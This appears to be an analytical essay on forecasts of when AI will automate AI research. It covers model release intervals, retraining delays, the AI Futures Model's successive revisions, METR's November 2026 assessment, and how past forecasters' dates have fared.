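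| Model | Release | Months since the one above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 2 |

The average interval is 2.8 months, but the list mixes three product lines. The releases of its three Opus models are six months and three months apart. Adding the smaller releases would shorten the average further. Some new versions may come from further training of an existing model rather than training from scratch, and a version number doesn't show which.

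Internal use makes the last interval especially misleading. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February. It released Mythos Preview on 7 April, and only to selected organisations, but its staff had been using the model since 24 February, according to the AI Futures Project. If training took about three months, Mythos Preview was already in training when customers first got Opus 4.6, so the two months between the releases can't be how long Opus 4.6 took to help build Mythos Preview.

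A constant lag between internal use and release shifts every point on a trend by the same amount without changing the slope, but a changing lag alters the slope. Suppose a company's staff get two models a year apart, and the second scores 15 ECI points higher. If the first is released after two weeks and the second after three months, their release dates are 14.5 months apart, and progress appears to be 12.4 points a year instead of 15.

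Mixing release dates with internal-use dates is worse. In Anthropic's surveys, AI's contribution doubled every two months between Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview. Dating Mythos Preview by its internal use but Sonnet 4.5 by its release would shorten the doubling time to 1.6 months, even though the survey answers were the same.

If a company delays the release of a finished model for safety reasons but its staff already use it, the gap between releases grows while research still speeds up. If the company pauses training or forbids internal use, the generation time itself gets longer. Forecasters can't tell these cases apart from public release dates alone, and those dates leave out models that are never released.

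### The time needed to retrain

Training each generation of models takes months. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson treat this as one of two obstacles that would slow an acceleration in software. Davidson estimated the size of the delay in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought piece he describes as a rough note.

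He assumed that once AI does all the research, software must double in quality about five times before its pace of improvement doubles. For the whole round to go twice as fast, the company must also halve its training time. It can do this by using one doubling in training efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The pace then doubles after six doublings of software rather than five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

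The delay from retraining matters more when acceleration would otherwise be fast. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two. But Forethought's later simulations imply a requirement of about 20 doublings at their median inputs, so the extra doubling from retraining would add only 5%.

Davidson's spreadsheet models give much longer delays. They start with software improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025 and calculate how many months pass before capability becomes infinite.

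| Doublings of software before its pace doubles | Months without retraining | Months if the first training run takes 30 days | Months if it takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The simple analysis assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. In the spreadsheets, automation arrives suddenly, while training still takes 30 or 100 days. Part of the slowdown also comes from having less compute for research, because the versions with retraining spend half their compute on it. The model reaches infinity only because it has no minimum training time. With a minimum, Ord's theorem would rule that out.

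Epoch AI finds that the time spent training leading language models has grown by about 1.4x a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, a limit the trend would reach around 2027. A company that wants shorter rounds would have to reverse this trend by using more chips at once or accepting a smaller gain in capability from each run.

The AI Futures Project left retraining out of its model until its August 2026 update. The full model now simulates the leading company's training run, so better algorithms no longer take full effect as soon as someone discovers them. This change makes the forecast takeoff (the period of rapid progress after the automated coder arrives) somewhat slower and lowers the chance of a very fast one. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, took the earlier omission as a sign that the model might be missing other unavoidable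 delays, so he gave each of his simulations a 25% chance of having a minimum takeoff length of six months.

### Improvements that need no new training run

A company can improve some parts of an AI system without training a new model from scratch. Forethought lists better prompts, better tool use, cheaper ways to run the model, and perhaps fine-tuning, which adjusts a model after its initial training. It thinks large gains of this kind could let AI progress accelerate very quickly even if full training runs remain slow.

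Ord accepts that some improvement loops are very short. An AI might redesign its scaffold, the software that gives it instructions and tools, in seconds, whereas improving initial training takes months and developing a new way to manufacture chips takes decades. But he expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if the rest of the system stays the same. For example, an agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold is still limited by the underlying model.

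Fast improvements could still shorten the slower rounds. If better tools doubled research speed each round in the worked example, instead of multiplying it by 1.5, rounds would last 6, 4, 3 and 2.5 months. They would approach the two-month minimum sooner but wouldn't get below it.

That minimum would no longer apply if fine-tuning alone could keep producing better AI researchers. This is more plausible than endless improvement of a scaffold, because fine-tuning changes the model itself, and recent progress has relied heavily on reinforcement learning after the initial training. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report the generation times of both kinds of training. Forecasters would also need to know how much each round of fine-tuning adds. If the gains shrank rapidly, further progress would still depend on the next full training run, even if the rounds were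 short.

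## Published forecasts and their record

The AI Futures Project combines uplift, capability trends, feedback and training time in one simulation, the AI Futures Model, and revises its forecasts every few months. The project's forecasters pushed their dates back by at least two years during 2025, then brought them forward by even more in 2026. By November 2026, all of them expected AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027.

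### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) runs many simulations, each with different inputs from the ranges that an author considers plausible. It describes three stages, the first of which ends when the automated coder arrives.

In the second stage, AI does all the coding but people still choose the experiments. This stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher. At that point a company would rather rely on its AIs alone than on the world's best researchers without AI. The stage is shorter if AI already has good research taste when it takes over coding, and longer if a shortage of compute for experiments limits the value of the extra code.

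The third stage runs from the SAR to superintelligence. On the way, simulations pass "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Progress in this stage depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs it doesn't, and each doubling of research uplift would take 20% longer than the last if nothing else improved. In 38% of his simulations, taste improves fast enough that the doublings speed up. The other simulations can still reach superintelligence, but they need more compute.

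For the first stage, the August 2026 version offers three ways to estimate how capable an automated coder must be, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call anchors:

- **Uplift.** The forecaster enters present coding uplift and the doubling time of uplift minus one, as in the three-parameter formula. The model treats coding as a range of tasks of varying difficulty and calculates the capability at which AI could do them all. It therefore needs no threshold such as 20x.
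- **Time horizon.** The forecaster chooses the horizon that an automated coder would need and how quickly horizons grow with capability.
- **Revenue.** The forecaster chooses the annual revenue that the leading AI company would have when the automated coder arrives.

Each author sets his own weights for uplift, time horizon and revenue, and uplift gets the most weight. The authors are more confident about how much uplift an automated coder would provide than about its time horizon or its maker's revenue. They also expect uplift minus one to follow a simpler curve than time horizons do. The forecast depends heavily on the shape of the time horizon curve. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's inputs gave an arrival date for the automated coder of 2029 if time horizons grew faster than exponentially, and 2034 if they grew exponentially.

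### Forecasting from revenue

AI company revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI. If the ECI rises 15 points a year, that implies about tenfold revenue growth a year, a rate Anthropic sustained for several years. The authors expect slower growth, and their median estimate of the current rate is five- to sevenfold a year.

Suppose the leading company earns $50 billion a year and would earn $1 trillion with an automated coder (both figures are invented). Its revenue must grow 20-fold, which takes 16 months if revenue grows tenfold a year and 22 months if it grows fivefold. If the threshold is $10 trillion instead, those times become 28 and 40 months. Nobody has a good way to choose between the two thresholds, because a company could automate its own programming long before its customers reorganise their businesses around AI.

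The method has one advantage over extending a line through past revenue, which is that it predicts revenue from capability, not directly from the date, so faster capability growth also brings the revenue threshold closer. But revenue can also grow because a company raises its margins or moves chips from research to serving customers, which would make its AI models look more capable than they are.

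### When three methods agree

In August, Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same date for the automated coder. He had guessed the inputs without working out in his head what dates they would give, and he took the agreement as some reason for more confidence.

It is a weak reason, because Kokotajlo chose the required time horizon, the revenue threshold and the doubling time of uplift himself, presumably with some overall sense of how close the automated coder was. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and the inputs leave a lot of room for such bias. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if each takes four months.

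The methods also rely on the same capability trend. If the ECI rose by 12 points a year instead of 15, AI's contribution would double every 6.25 months instead of every five, and revenue would grow tenfold in 15 months instead of 12. Time horizons would also grow more slowly. All three dates would move later together and still agree.

If each method has a standard error of 12 months, averaging three independent methods would reduce it to about 7 months, but averaging three methods whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 would reduce it only to about 11. The agreement shows that Kokotajlo's beliefs about uplift, horizons and revenue are consistent with each other, but it adds little evidence about whether they are true.

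### How the dates moved

The table gives the medians of the two authors who have forecast throughout. The milestones differ between rows. The "superhuman coder" milestone is similar to the "automated coder" milestone but somewhat more demanding.

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in 2030, SAR in 2031 | Automated coder in mid-2032 |
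| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Automated coder in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than in April; SAR by the end of 2028 | Slightly earlier than in April; SAR around 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 |

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, depicts AI passing human level in mid-2027. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by one of the contributors, Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved to 2028, and other members of the team expected it even later. The scenario was closer to an 80th-percentile fast case than to the team's central forecast.

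In December, the forecast dates moved later mostly because of repairs to the model. With Lifland's median inputs, the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from reducing the modeled effect of AI assistance before coding is fully automated. In the old model, a permanent 2x uplift permanently doubled the growth of software efficiency, with no allowance for ideas getting harder to find. A bug had also exaggerated the uplift from intermediate models. Three other changes each added about a year: slower projected growth in compute and staff, counting compute for experiments, and revised estimates of other inputs.

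By April 2026 the evidence pointed to earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives faster time-horizon growth as a main reason. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. The update puts their previous medians at late 2029 and early 2032, a few months earlier than the December post did. In August, the uplift and revenue methods changed the dates only slightly.

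The August update also clarified that the dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which had previously been unclear. Forecasting an actual date therefore requires a separate forecast of politics and company policy. If a forecaster gives the SAR a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and a 25% chance to a slowdown long enough to prevent that, the overall chance is 45%. The distinction matters more now that Anthropic's chief executive has called for the industry to slow down.

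The forecasters then adjust the model's output using their own judgement. In December, Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data, and Kokotajlo added a year. In August, Lifland again moved his forecast later for these reasons. Brendan Halstead cut the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, while Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier.

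When forecasters allowed for unknown mistakes, they almost always moved their forecasts later. Lifland defended his allowance by pointing out that a similar one had worked well for him with the *AI 2027* model. But unknown mistakes can also make a forecast too late, and three months after the August update the authors decided that their forecast had been too late.

### The November revision

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded within a week to METR's assessment of Anthropic. It used METR's estimates to derive a 1.7x speedup due to AI. In August, even the model with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive set, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

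All of the authors now think that the SAR will probably arrive in 2027 without a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their post extrapolates several quantities:

| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how far AI automates its tasks | Late 2027 |
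| Growth in the uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These methods have even more in common than the three in August did. Most of them use Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it, so if METR has overestimated the acceleration, most of the dates are too early.

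The February date is the least trustworthy. The forecasters produced it by discarding every simulation that didn't match METR's estimate, which left only a small and extreme part of the original forecast. In the typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's spring tests, in which models rarely improved on a researcher's next step when it was already a good one, though Anthropic's unreleased models may be much better. When the forecasters also required simulations to show a 1.2x speedup in May, the predicted date moved later. They have explored why the forecasting model failed but reached no firm conclusion, and if its structure is wrong, choosing among its simulations won't fix it.

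How far to revise forecasts depends on how much one trusts METR's central estimate. The bottom of METR's range is a speedup of only about 1.2x. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complains that the redacted report "is missing too much". METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but Infobae reports that METR changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and isn't confident in that conclusion.

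thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, accepts the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%. He also asks why forecasters needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. That is a fair criticism of how little the August forecast moved, though an outside estimate from private data is better evidence than the companies' own statements. A date in 2027 seems quite possible, but the November post treats one uncertain measurement as if it settled more than it does.

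### Other forecasters, other questions

Other published forecasts range from 2027 to the middle of the century. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on other questions) about a threefold acceleration of AI progress. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Jack Clark of Anthropic gave his probabilities in May. A September paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki, Clark and others discussed the automation of long research projects. OpenAI's target, as The Indian Express describes it, is an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment.

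| Forecast | What has to happen | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot | AI progress becomes three times as fast by 2029 | Experts 20%, superforecasters 8% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agree that AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, median year 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |
| Clark | An AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 |
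| Hinton, Bengio and others | AI can automate research projects that take months | Possibly by mid-2028, on tentative extrapolations |
| OpenAI | The company has an automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |

Several of these answers are compatible. AI could automate projects lasting months in 2028 while people still choose the projects, and OpenAI could meet its target with a system that makes its researchers much faster but cannot replace them. Progress could also triple in speed without either happening. The 8% and 20% that METR's respondents gave are not estimates of the chance of a fully automated AI company.

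Clark and Kokotajlo nearly agreed. In August Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a SAR by the end of 2028, while Clark gave 60% for a similar milestone. Clark's figure had no condition about slowdowns, so their views may have differed slightly more than the numbers suggest.

The institute's median of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives this century. The panel put the chance of that at 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly half of 80%, or 40%, and the unconditional median is later than 2050. The 40% is approximate because the medians for the two questions may come from different people. Waiting for most of a panel to agree that AGI exists could also add years to the forecast.

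The wording of a question can change forecasts even when the same group answers. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the automation of all human occupations. Machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap must come from the wording of the questions.

Different definitions explain only part of the gap, because forecasters also disagree about how fast AI will improve. TED-AI has to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is at least as hard as beating a 90th-percentile professional, yet the AI Futures Project expects it about two decades before the institute's experts expect AGI. In April, Lifland and Kokotajlo used the same model to forecast the same milestone, and their dates were two years apart.

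### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasters can't yet score the predicted dates for an automated coder or SAR, because neither exists, but they can score intermediate predictions, of which *AI 2027* made many. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A July note raised this to about 75%, and the August update gave 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and how one averages them. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

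The 65% average includes a much lower score for uplift, the quantity that matters most here. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift was at only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, while benchmark scores and data centre construction accounted for much of the average. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since risen above the prediction.

The uplift score was low partly because, after publishing the scenario, the authors lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping at the scenario's start. Suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.3x to 1.9x and the best current estimate is 1.4x (invented numbers, chosen to give 17%). Measured from 1.3x, uplift has risen by 0.1, about 17% of the predicted 0.6. But if uplift really started at 1.05x, it has risen by 0.35, more than half of the predicted rise. The scenario was too optimistic about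 the level of uplift, but less wrong about its growth than the score suggests.

By November, the authors estimated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Uplift did grow in the meantime, but such a large swing from their earlier estimate also shows how uncertain the estimates are. The November figure comes from one company and measures the pace of progress, not staff productivity.

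Most other forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. The Forecasting Research Institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to discount the 2050 date, though poor forecasts of benchmark results don't prove that the panel is wrong about whole occupations. Naam argues that *AI 2027* errs in the opposite direction, greatly overestimating the length of real research tasks AI can do.

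Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they expected within six months took six to eighteen months. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 to expect systems matching Nobel laureates in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. If those systems also take one to three times as long as predicted, they would arrive between late 2026 and early 2031, a range too wide to help much with planning.

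Older forecasts erred in both directions. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI for 2010, and Cotra's 2020 report, which based its estimate on the compute needed to train a human brain, gave a median of 2050. Davidson's later model gave 2040 when he built it. Its equations may be fine, but compute and algorithmic progress both grew faster than he had assumed, and with the actual figures the model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

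Kokotajlo's good forecasting record is mostly on technology. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 and found that its technical predictions had held up but most of its political and cultural ones had not. *AI 2027* shows signs of the same pattern. Its authors say their largest error was about how much public attention AI would get, and China has apparently not merged its AI projects as the scenario predicted. Kokotajlo's technical record is therefore little help in judging whether governments or companies will slow development, and his dates are conditional on that.

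### Updating when a new model comes out

A forecaster should write down predictions before each release, including the new model's ECI score, the uplift and the resulting date, with a range for each. Otherwise they can too easily decide afterwards that the result was roughly what they expected. The August model's failure is clear only because its authors had published probabilities.

Kokotajlo's August inputs of 2x uplift, a five-month doubling time and a 20x threshold put the automated coder in May 2028. They imply an uplift of 3.3x for a model released six months later, in February 2027. The ECI was at 161 in August and rising 15 points a year, so that model should score 168.5. If it scores 172.5 instead, the best estimate of its uplift is 4.5x.

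The next step is to correct for the model being above trend. Its four extra points equal about 3.2 months of progress, so it is where the forecaster expected to be after 9.2 months rather than six. AI's contribution has grown from 1 to 3.5, or 1.8 doublings. The doubling time is 3.3 months if measured over six months, but 5.1 months if measured over 9.2, which is very close to the original assumption. The model was more capable than expected, and uplift rose about as much as the extra capability would suggest.

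The forecaster should then update the level and the growth separately:

| Assumption after the release | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| Lead disappears, doubling time stays at five months | May 2028 |
| Lead lasts, doubling time stays at five months | February 2028 |
| Uncorrected doubling time of 3.3 months | October 2027 |

One release is good evidence about the level but poor evidence about growth. If each of the two uplift estimates could misstate AI's contribution by a factor of 1.5, the corrected doubling time could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 months. It makes sense to leave the doubling time near five months and choose between the first two rows, giving the second more weight if the next models keep the lead. Anthropic's later models kept the lead after Claude Mythos Preview. If several releases in a row are above the old trend, the forecaster should stop treating each as an exception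 and raise the trend.

The forecast range should allow for errors that affect every method at once. A forecaster can do this by changing a shared input in every method and recalculating, for example by slowing the ECI trend or halving the AI contribution that staff report. With a five-month doubling time, halving the contribution delays the forecast by five months, from February to July 2028, whichever survey average the forecaster prefers. Several methods that use the same company's data should count as little more than one method.

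The range won't necessarily shrink with each release. One of the authors, answering a reader of the AI Futures Project, expected a year of data to reduce the uncertainty on average, but said it could grow if the automated coder seemed likely to arrive later. The remaining probability would then spread over more years, partly because the authors project slower growth in compute and staff later on.
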